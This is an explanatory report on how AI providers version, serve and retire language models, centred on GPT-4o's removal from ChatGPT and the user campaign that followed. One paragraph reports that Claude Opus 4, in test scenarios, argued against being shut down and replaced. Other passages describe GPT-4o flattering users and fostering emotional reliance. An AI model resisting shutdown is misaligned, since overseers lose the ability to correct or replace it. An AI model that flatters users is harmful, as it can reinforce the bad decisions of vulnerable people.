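# Retired language models: why old versions are hard to restore and how post-training changes what users experience

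## What makes up the model version a user talks to?

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own computers and offer them to the public as chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and to software developers as a paid service. They release new versions every few months and withdraw the old ones. People used to an old version often find that its replacement writes or behaves differently. The best documented cases are GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, and Claude Opus 3, a 2024 model that Anthropic retired from its developer service in January 2026.

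The core of a model version is a very large file of numbers, surrounded by several layers of software and instructions. The company can change most of these layers separately, without changing the version's name. If a user finds that the assistant has turned cold, the numbers may have changed, or the company may have given the same model new instructions. Restoring the old behavior would require a different fix in each case.

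### The numbers and where they come from

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate a reply. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions that use the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. A large model has billions of weights, and gpt-oss-120b has close to 120 billion. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it is one of two models the company released in August 2025 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run the model. Weights do not change while people chat. If an assistant seems to know its user better after a month, that is because the app sends stored text along with each message.

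Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer starts with random weights and trains the model on a very large amount of text to predict each token from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and many styles of writing, but has no settled manner of its own. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

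Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers first train the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developers update the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. Developers can post-train one base model into several different models. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that ChatGPT's voice and image features use a base model similar to GPT-4o's but are different models, which is why they stayed when OpenAI retired the text model.

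### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed set of weights with its own name, usually a dated one such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Developers who build on a snapshot should get the same weights next month. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot, so developers who build on one may get different weights later.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. OpenAI's gpt-4o is an alias, as is Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the most recent dated snapshot of that model. But the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation, and each new name refers to one fixed set of weights. Anthropic calls the belief that these names are aliases a common misconception, though an understandable one, since its earlier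 undated names were aliases. Google points its "latest" names to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email, and promises only that its stable models "usually don't change". The "Latest" option in ChatGPT's menu is also an alias. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, it means GPT-6.2 on accounts that have received that update, while people who picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stay on that model.

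All of these are promises by the provider. Customers cannot inspect the weights, so they have to rely on those promises and on what they can detect by testing.

### GPT-4o as a family of models

One model name can cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page for developers lists three snapshots of the model, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. The short name gpt-4o points to the August snapshot, so a developer who uses it does not get the newest one.

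ChatGPT had its own series of GPT-4o versions, with changes announced in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. OpenAI wrote that it would have liked to say exactly how the model's responses differed after the August update, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. The January update moved the end of the training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and brought more emoji. The March update brought fewer emoji and a slightly more concise style. The April update made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. By then OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch, each with new post-training, which changed the model's weights while its name stayed the same.

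Developers could also use ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI described as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page lists only this alias and no dated snapshot. When the company released the March 2025 update, it said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model within weeks, but its list of GPT-4o snapshots stops at November 2024. Judging by OpenAI's lists, a person who grew attached to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 was using weights that never had a dated name. After the company removed chatgpt-4o-latest from its developer service on 17 February 2026, no public name pointed to those weights, though dated snapshots of closely related versions remained.

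OpenAI still updates models without changing their names. Since May 2026 it has offered developers an alias called chat-latest. In its *Changelog*, the company recommends other models for finished products because it will regularly change the snapshot behind the alias. It has also updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT without renaming it.

### The app and the API

In consumer products such as ChatGPT and the Claude apps, the company chooses which models to offer, writes the standing instructions and stores the user's history. Developers can also pay to use the models through an API (application programming interface). Their program sends text to a model they choose by name, along with instructions they write, and receives the reply.

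OpenAI can remove a model from ChatGPT while keeping it in the API, or the reverse. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but that nothing would change in the API for the time being. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers also kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to keep the model available by setting up a version of GPT-4o on their own computers through the API. These setups ran only the chat interface locally, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI will shut down the last two dated snapshots of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. GPT-4.5 left the API first, in July 2025, while OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for paying users and scheduled its removal from there for June 2026.

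In the rest of this report, a deprecated model is one that is still available but whose retirement the provider has announced. A retired model is one that the provider no longer offers in a given product. Its weights may still exist, and another product may still serve it (run it on hardware to answer requests).

Providers do not keep to these meanings. OpenAI's *Deprecations* comes close, calling a model deprecated from the day of the announcement and using "sunset" or "shut down" for the end of access. But OpenAI also tells ChatGPT users that GPT-4o was "deprecated" on 13 February 2026, the day it was removed from the app. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a deprecated model still works, but the company advises against using it and has named a replacement. An older version of the same page used the word only for models closed to new customers. In September 2026, Google placed almost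 the same restriction on its Gemini 2.5 models, limiting them to people who had used them before, but said they were "not deprecated". AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers the models resold through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, uses the statuses Active, Legacy and End-of-Life instead. Amazon also sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, as Google does for those its cloud manages, so Anthropic's dates may not apply everywhere.

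### From the weights to the reply

What people experience as "the model" includes the weights, the layers between the user's message and the weights, and the layers between the weights and the reply. These layers are easiest to follow in roughly the order a message reaches them.

In some products, software called a router first decides which model will answer. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT switch automatically between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as how often users changed models by hand, so the same question could go to a different model a month later under the same label. The router also sent messages with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. Users could not always tell when a switch had happened. OpenAI noted that when GPT-5.5's Instant setting passed a request to Thinking, ChatGPT might not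 show the thinking if it was brief. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company ended this automatic switching for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026, except for safety purposes. Usage limits can also change the model. When subscribers on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking.

The app then places a system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider, before the conversation. Anthropic says in *System prompts* that it periodically updates the prompt in its apps and that these updates do not apply to the API, so the same Claude weights can behave differently in the two places. For current models, Anthropic publishes only one of the versions of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. A system prompt can have a large effect on a model's personality. In January 2026,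 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational with what it called a system prompt update. The system prompt is also by far the quickest layer to change. When OpenAI was dealing with a flattery problem in April 2025, it changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Memory and tools add more text to each request. For memory, the app draws on notes and past conversations. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Tools let the model search the web, run code or make images, and their results become part of the material for the reply. By default, a temporary chat in ChatGPT leaves out memory, plugins and the user's own instructions. This is the closest a user can get in the app to using the model without their own history, though OpenAI's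 system prompt is presumably still there.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the provider decides how much of it each setting allows. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two GPT-5.2 settings because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who had chosen Extended got less thinking time than before, although the model and its name hadn't changed.

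Sampling settings govern the choice of each token. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, the software picks that token with probability

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5 these become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and the writing grows more predictable. Two further settings cut off unlikely tokens: top_k keeps only the *k* likeliest, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to *p*. Developers have long been able to adjust all this, but the option is disappearing. OpenAI accepts no custom temperature or top_p for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic removed all three settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026.

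The last part is a set of safety filters, separate programs that check requests and replies and can block them or stop a conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the real-time checks around GPT-5.6 occasionally affect legitimate requests. A user who gets such a refusal may well think it came from the model.

In an app, every layer, including the weights, can change while the model's name stays the same. An API snapshot fixes the weights and leaves the system prompt to the developer, but Anthropic warns that it can still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed model. It says these updates occasionally produce "minor" differences in behaviour, but gives no measurements. The differences are not always small, at least with images. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how its software encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without renaming either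 model, and advised developers who relied on image inputs to rerun their evaluations.

| Layer | Who controls it | Can a user see it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | In the API, a new snapshot has a new name; in an app, only if the provider announces the change |
| Router | Provider; users can often pick a model | Sometimes |
| System prompt | Provider in the app, developer in the API | Partly; Anthropic publishes one version |
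| Memory | Provider and user | Users can change the settings, but do not see all the text that the app adds |
| Tools | Provider in the app, developer in the API | Usually |
| Thinking time | Provider sets the levels; users on some plans choose among them | The chosen level, yes; the amount of thinking behind it, no |
| Sampling settings | Provider; developers on some older models | Only developers who set the values themselves |
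| Safety filters and serving software | Provider | Rarely, apart from a refusal or a notice |

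## Why do providers retire older versions?

Providers mostly say they need the computing capacity. Anthropic retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". OpenAI gave a similar reason in November 2026, when it set a date for removing GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT. It said it usually retires models two generations behind the newest to free computing resources for the stronger ones, according to the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网) in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026).

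A large part of the cost of serving a model is the same however few people use it, so an old model with few users can still be expensive to run.

### The cost of keeping a model loaded

Language models run on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. The model's weights have to be in the GPUs' fast memory before they can work on a reply. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 400 gigabytes. That takes at least five GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and in practice more, since every open conversation also needs memory. Loading the weights from storage can take minutes, so a provider that wants to answer quickly keeps them loaded even when no one is using the model.

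Batching, which means working on many people's requests at the same time, makes tokens cheap. To produce a token, a GPU reads the weights from its memory and does little arithmetic with each one, so it spends most of its time reading. Suppose a GPU holds 60 gigabytes of weights and can read 3,000 gigabytes a second. One pass through the weights takes 20 milliseconds, so a single conversation gets at most 50 tokens a second. If 100 people are waiting, the software can advance all 100 conversations in the same pass, and the GPU produces 5,000 tokens a second for almost the same money. Larger batches keep lowering the cost per token until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck or the conversations fill the remaining memory.

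Requests can share a pass only if they use the same weights. If those 100 people split evenly across ten models, the provider needs ten sets of GPUs, each working on a batch of ten, and every token costs about ten times as much.

An illustrative example, which does not use any provider's real costs, shows how much this matters. Sixteen GPUs at $2.50 an hour each cost $28,800 for a 30-day month. If together they can produce 10,000 tokens a second, their capacity is about 25,920 million tokens a month. When customers use a fraction *u* of that capacity, the cost per million tokens is

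$28,800 / (25,920 × *u*)

At full use (*u* = 1) this comes to about $1.11, and at 2 per cent use to about $56. The provider's monthly bill is $28,800 in both cases, but at 2 per cent use the GPUs are idle nearly all the time. A careful provider would also keep a second copy running in case the first fails, which for an unpopular model doubles the bill without serving any more users.

According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the cost and complexity of keeping models public "scales roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". This is consistent with the example, in which ten little-used models cost about ten times as much as one. Anthropic published no supporting figures, and a provider could make costs grow more slowly by loading an old model only when somebody asks for it, which would make that person wait, or by putting several small models on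 one machine. Anthropic calls retirement "currently necessary" and says it is exploring ways to keep some models available as the costs come down. Keeping the weights in storage, which it has promised to do, is cheap by comparison.

### Charging more for an old model

People who love an old model could pay to keep it running. In the example, 144 subscribers at $200 a month would cover the sixteen GPUs. Even at 2 per cent use, each subscriber could have 3.6 million tokens a month, or about 2.7 million words. The provider could lower the price by running the model slowly or only at certain hours, so that it could process requests in larger batches.

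This works if the provider can get more GPUs at the market price. If it can't, the cost of keeping the old model is what the same GPUs would have earned running a new one. If the new model sold for $10 per million tokens and people used all the capacity, the sixteen GPUs would bring in about $259,000 a month. The old model would need about 1,300 subscribers at $200 to match that. This is much harder than reaching 144, but a model with a devoted following among ChatGPT's users could still do it.

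On these numbers, hardware costs alone look like a weak reason to withdraw a well-loved model. But a real deployment might use far more than sixteen GPUs, and staff may cost more than the machines. Five engineers at $30,000 a month each would cost $150,000 a month, about five times as much as the GPUs in the example, and subscribers would have to cover both.

Some businesses may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o available to paying ChatGPT subscribers, as part of their ordinary subscription, from August 2025 to February 2026. It then withdrew the model, saying that hardly anyone was using it.

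### How many people still chose GPT-4o?

In its January 2026 announcement, OpenAI wrote that "only 0.1% of users" were still choosing GPT-4o each day and that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2. When Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025, he had said OpenAI would watch usage before deciding how long to keep its older models. An article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), recounts this and describes a petition of 2 February 2026 that disputed the 0.1% figure. The petitioners objected that free users could not select GPT-4o, and that for months ChatGPT had automatically switched everyone else to GPT-5, so they had to change back by hand.

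Both objections have some merit. OpenAI did not say which users it had counted. If it counted everyone, free users lowered the percentage because they did not have the option. For example, if 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users were paying, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the option. If OpenAI counted only paying users, this correction does not apply.

The effect of the default is harder to estimate. OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users, and many people never open a model menu. If half of the subscribers who preferred GPT-4o stayed with the default, the share who preferred it would be 4 per cent rather than 2 per cent. For the share to be 10 per cent, four out of five would have to have stayed with the default. That seems high given how vocal GPT-4o's admirers were, though occasional users may well have done so. The daily count also understates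 how many people used GPT-4o at all, because someone who used it once a week would be counted on only one day in seven.

Together, the objections show that OpenAI's number is a poor measure of how many subscribers liked GPT-4o, but not that the model was popular. Under most reasonable assumptions, a few per cent of subscribers regularly chose it.

The 0.1 per cent figure is also a weak argument for retiring GPT-4o on grounds of cost. For every 100 million people who use ChatGPT on a given day, 100,000 would be using GPT-4o. If each of them received 5,000 tokens of replies, the model would have to produce an average of about 5,800 tokens a second. That is 58 per cent of the capacity in the example above, and the sixteen GPUs might not be enough at busy hours. GPT-4o's hardware was therefore probably not idle, though OpenAI may still have had better uses for it.

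OpenAI gave a similar reason again in May 2026, when it announced that it would remove o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT as part of retiring "older models with limited usage". At that point only paying users could reach either model, and they had to find it through the settings, so the low usage was partly a result of where OpenAI had put the models.

### Engineering, menus and safety

OpenAI also wrote that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use. This is a sensible reason, because whenever the company changes a tool, a safety filter or the serving software, somebody has to check that the change works with each model on offer. Old models can also keep old features in use. In May 2026 OpenAI dropped canvas, ChatGPT's separate window for editing documents and code, from GPT-5.5. Paying users could still use it through the older models until OpenAI removed those.

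OpenAI gave developers a different explanation in an email discussed in a 2026 thread on its forum, *Deprecation notice*. The company said it was withdrawing older models from the API "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". The email listed 29 models and a number of fine-tuned versions, which customers had trained further on their own examples. One developer replied that this was "simply not a good enough reason" to shut down models that people had relied on for years and spent a lot of time adapting. Another said they would rather move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models than do any more fine-tuning with OpenAI.

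A long list of models confuses people in ChatGPT, but the developers have a point that it matters less in the API, where they write a model's name into a program once and need never look at the list again. Still, the email is fairly good evidence that a long list is hard to manage. It named an embedding model (a model that turns text into numbers for searching) that OpenAI did not intend to withdraw, and a version of GPT-4 that, according to one developer, was already gone.

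Providers also cite safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their retirement schedules by saying that they retire older models as they launch "safer and more capable" ones. A company has probably learned something about safety in two years, and may prefer not to run a model it trained without that knowledge. OpenAI also reserves the right to shorten its notice periods over safety or compliance concerns. However, its announcement about GPT-4o did not give safety as a reason, even though families were by then suing the company over conversations with that model. Safety may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI's stated reasons offer no evidence that it did.

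Anthropic thinks retiring models carries safety risks. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred to use ethical means, but when the scenario offered no ethical option, it sometimes behaved in ways that Anthropic considered misaligned. Anthropic says retirement also hurts users who value a particular model and researchers who want to compare old models with new ones. It still retires models because it sees no other way to free enough capacity.

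### Notice periods in the API

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image models and for specialized variants, such as those for coding. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice.

OpenAI has kept to this with several of its main models. It announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 and o3 would leave the API on 11 December, and on 1 October that GPT-5.1 would follow on 1 April 2027. But it gave only three months' notice for the last two GPT-4o snapshots, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down in January 2027. The same dates apply to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

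OpenAI's schedule does not explain the shorter period. These models are not previews, and they do not resemble the coding, chat and research variants it lists as examples of the three-month class. OpenAI could have invoked the exception for safety or compliance, but there is no sign that it did, and a safety problem specific to GPT-4o would not easily explain why it withdrew GPT-4.1 on the same day. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that OpenAI wanted to retire a whole generation of models at once. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models and for GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, so it evidently believes that a small new model can do the work of a large old one. If so, each request also becomes cheaper to serve.

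Providers sometimes give customers more time. OpenAI's email had given 23 July 2026 as the last day for a GPT-4o mini snapshot that reads text aloud. Developers complained that its successor did not follow instructions properly. The snapshot disappeared from the list, then returned, and now has a retirement date of 6 January 2027.

Anthropic gives developers less warning before retiring a model than it used to. Under its late 2024 policy, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice, except for the Claude 1 family, which got 60 days because its use was limited. The minimum is now 60 days for every publicly released model. The practice changed around mid-2025. Claude Opus 3 got just over six months' notice in June 2025, but six weeks later Anthropic gave the two Claude Sonnet 3.5 snapshots 76 days. All of its retirement notices with a fixed date in 2026 have allowed 60 to 62 days.

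Anthropic's old policy also guaranteed that each new model would be available for at least a year. Anthropic now publishes a tentative date, usually one year after release, before which it does not expect to retire the model. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on the first day this allowed, but some models stay longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date on 15 October 2026 and is still available, with no retirement announced. Microsoft, which sells access to Claude through Microsoft Foundry, follows Anthropic's dates.

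Google runs two services with different retirement practices. According to Google Cloud's *model versions*, Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and closes the old model to new users a month before that date. Both snapshots of Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted exactly a year there, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lasted nearly sixteen months.

Google can retire models much faster on the Gemini API, which it aims at individual developers and smaller companies. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash there as a finished product on 13 August 2026. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September. Google gave users of Gemini 3 Pro Preview eleven days' notice, then redirected that name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The much older Gemini 2.5 models stayed available, but only to existing users, a limit Google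 said it needed to preserve capacity. On 1 December it announced upcoming deprecations and automatic routing for these models and for Gemini 4 Argon, then seven weeks old, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

Automatic routing is convenient for developers who only want their program to keep working, but it may be the worst way to retire a model for those who care how the model behaves. A request for Gemini 3.7 Flash on the Gemini API still gets an answer, but from different weights. On Anthropic's API, a request to a retired model fails with an error, so the developer finds out at once.

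### Shorter lifetimes in ChatGPT

OpenAI's promise of six months' notice applies to the API. In ChatGPT, notice has ranged from 90 days for o3 to none for GPT-4o's first removal, which happened on the day GPT-5 came out. OpenAI announced the date of GPT-4o's second removal fifteen days ahead.

The lifetimes below run from a model's release or, where the snapshot has a date in its name, from that date.

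| Model and product | From | To | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 13 May 2024 | 13 Feb 2026 | 21 months | 15 days |
| GPT-4o (August snapshot) in the API | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5.1 in the API | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | 9 Jul 2026 | 23 Dec 2026 | 5 months | 30 days |
| Claude Opus 3 in the API | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
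| Claude Opus 4.1 in the API | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Gemini API | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months | 103 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in the Gemini API | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | None before the change |

GPT-5.1 is the clearest example of OpenAI keeping a model available to developers for longer than in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, but developers can use it for another year. The company automatically switched existing ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

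Later versions have not lasted much longer in the app. Jin (2026), in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября*, reported that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, less than six months after the date in its API name. Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*, reported that GPT-5.6 opened to ChatGPT users on 9 July. Its main version, Sol, leaves on 23 December. OpenAI usually retires models two generations back, so faster releases give users less time with each version. If a new generation arrives every three months, a model lasts about six.

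A month's notice gives users enough time to move their files and saved instructions to a new model, but it does not make the new model behave like the old one. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that fans of GPT-5.6, which had been in ChatGPT for four and a half months, were already calling GPT-6.2 inferior.

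## What did users lose when GPT-4o was retired?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. In August 2025 it gave no warning, and user protests led it to bring the model back for paying customers within days. In February 2026 it removed the model for good. Users wrote tens of thousands of posts about these decisions, which are the best record so far of what people lose when a provider retires a model. There was also a serious case for withdrawing GPT-4o, since families were suing OpenAI over deaths they blamed on long conversations with it.

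### Two removals and a long campaign

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. No model except the original ChatGPT model had been the default for longer, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Many people had probably never got used to any other version of ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the model menu the same day, and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

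Many users asked for GPT-4o back during a Reddit question-and-answer session with Sam Altman. Altman replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Subscribers soon regained access to the model, the only time the campaigners got what they asked for.

But subscribers who chose GPT-4o did not always get it. On 2 September OpenAI announced that it could send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Later that month users noticed that another model was answering when they wrote about their feelings. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that the system might switch models mid-conversation, and called this a safety measure. Users started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

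Posts with the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the final removal on 13 February 2026, by Wu's count. People shared screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the removal, one of the hosts said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. On 28 February, just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards, hundreds of paper cranes and messages from users about how the model had helped them.

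The campaign was still going in October 2026. 凤凰网 reported that 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available by 11 October. The petition started in April 2025, months before the model was first removed. Some campaigners now ask for less, such as publication of the weights or a promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded.

### Three studies of the posts

In Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two researchers read every English post on X with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared Japanese and English posts from about the first 48 hours after the removal, nearly all from X. Wu collected eight months of #keep4o posts in 38 languages and used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to sort them by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o.

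| Study | Sample | Attachment to the model | Work or practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 posts from 381 accounts | 402 posts (27%) | 192 posts (13%) |
| Naito | 74 Japanese and 76 English posts | 58 Japanese (78%) and 29 English (38%) | 14 posts (9%), on daily habits or the model's performance |
| Wu | 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts; 22,879 gave a reason | 8,403 posts (37% of those with a reason) | 2,597 posts (11% of those with a reason) |

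Lai's 13 per cent overstates how many posts described depending on GPT-4o for work. Lai calls the category "instrumental dependency", but most of its posts were included because the writer felt more confident, valued or understood, which has little to do with work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7 per cent, were about productivity or automating tasks. The 27 per cent for attachment is easier to interpret, because it mostly counts posts that describe the model as a friend or companion. In 93 posts, the writer expressed both kinds of dependence.

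Naito's sample is small, and the coding rules favour attachment, because Naito put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category. Even so, the gap between the languages is too large to be due to chance. Many of the English posts were jokes or memes that fitted no category. Without the unclassifiable posts, the share expressing attachment rises to 56 per cent in English and 91 per cent in Japanese, so humour explains only part of the difference. Naito attributes the rest to a more interdependent sense of self in Japanese culture. This may be right, but Naito did not measure anyone's sense of self, and people who post on X in Japanese may differ from those who post in English in many other ways.

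The protest looks less personal in Wu's much larger sample. Trust and the relationship with the model were the most common reason for keeping it, but 29 per cent of the posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights, and 28 per cent argued that no adequate substitute existed. Among the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46 per cent called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42 per cent that asked for access to GPT-4o. These figures are provisional because Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons against one person's judgement on 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, and has not yet run the same tests on the demands.

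This evidence doesn't show how common each kind of loss was among GPT-4o's users. Lai and Wu collected only posts with a hashtag that calls for keeping the model, so people who preferred GPT-5, or didn't care, hardly appear. Lai's sample also relies heavily on a few enthusiasts, with ten accounts writing 28 per cent of the posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that about 100,000 people were still using GPT-4o each day in early 2026. Even if each account in Wu's sample belonged to a different one of these users, the sample would include only about 6 per cent of them.

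The posts are much better evidence of the kinds of loss people felt than of how many people felt them. People write for an audience on X and may exaggerate their grief, but others may have been too embarrassed to admit to any, so it is hard to tell whether the posts overstate or understate the loss. Someone who used GPT-4o to tidy up reports may have switched to GPT-5 without comment, in which case the posts would understate GPT-4o's importance for work.

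### What people missed

People who used GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks by trial and error and written prompts to suit them. When OpenAI removed the model, much of that effort was wasted. Even a more capable replacement could be worse for them at first, because their prompts were written for GPT-4o. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". This complaint was strongest in August 2025, when nobody had time to prepare. By February 2026, users had had six months to adapt, and developers could still use dated snapshots through the API. For most people, this loss probably meant weeks of extra work.

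The change could affect writers for longer. Someone halfway through a novel needs the second half to sound like the first, so a model with a different style is a problem even if it writes better in general. In Lai's sample, one user complained that GPT-4o and o3 "were so much more creative than GPT-5". OpenAI accepted part of this criticism, explaining that it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The posts don't establish whether GPT-5 was less creative, but a writer may lose a useful tool either way.

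The most painful posts are from people who relied on GPT-4o for comfort. One wrote that it "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed", and another credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Some had named their companion and did not believe it could survive a change of model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Their doubt was reasonable because, although ChatGPT can pass a user's saved history to a new model, the new model has different weights and will respond to it differently.

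People can take this loss seriously without believing that GPT-4o understood anyone. If a person with few friends slept better after talking to it, that was a real benefit. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot like a journal or to practise social skills. She also thought that the most attached users might grieve as they would for a friend. But their distress alone is not evidence that GPT-4o was good for them, because people also suffer when they lose something they depend on too much.

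Many users objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-5. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Subscribers had paid for a service that let them choose between models, and they could judge better than OpenAI which one suited them. This argument holds even if GPT-4o was not the better model. The automatic switching that began in September 2025 gave users another reason to object, because the system sometimes overrode the model a user had picked from the menu.

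Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn private disappointment into collective protest. Among posts that mentioned losing choice, 28 per cent also used the language of rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. Talk of grief and friendship did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of the difference in rights language may come from the method, because Lai searched the posts for lists of phrases that overlap. "Removed without consent" is an example of lost choice and "consent" is an example of rights language, so a single complaint could count as both. The searches also found only about a tenth of the posts that human readers identified as complaints about lost choice.

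### The safety case against GPT-4o

GPT-4o's manner could also be dangerous. OpenAI withdrew one update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter users and go along with bad decisions. In a post on 26 August 2025, the company said GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". It also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, the kind people tend to have with an AI companion.

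A warm, agreeable model may be good company for someone who has had a bad day, but the same warmth and agreement could be disastrous for someone who is becoming delusional or thinking about suicide. The provider may not be able to tell the two people apart in time. If so, even a small number of deaths could outweigh a modest benefit to many thousands of users, which is the best argument for retiring GPT-4o.

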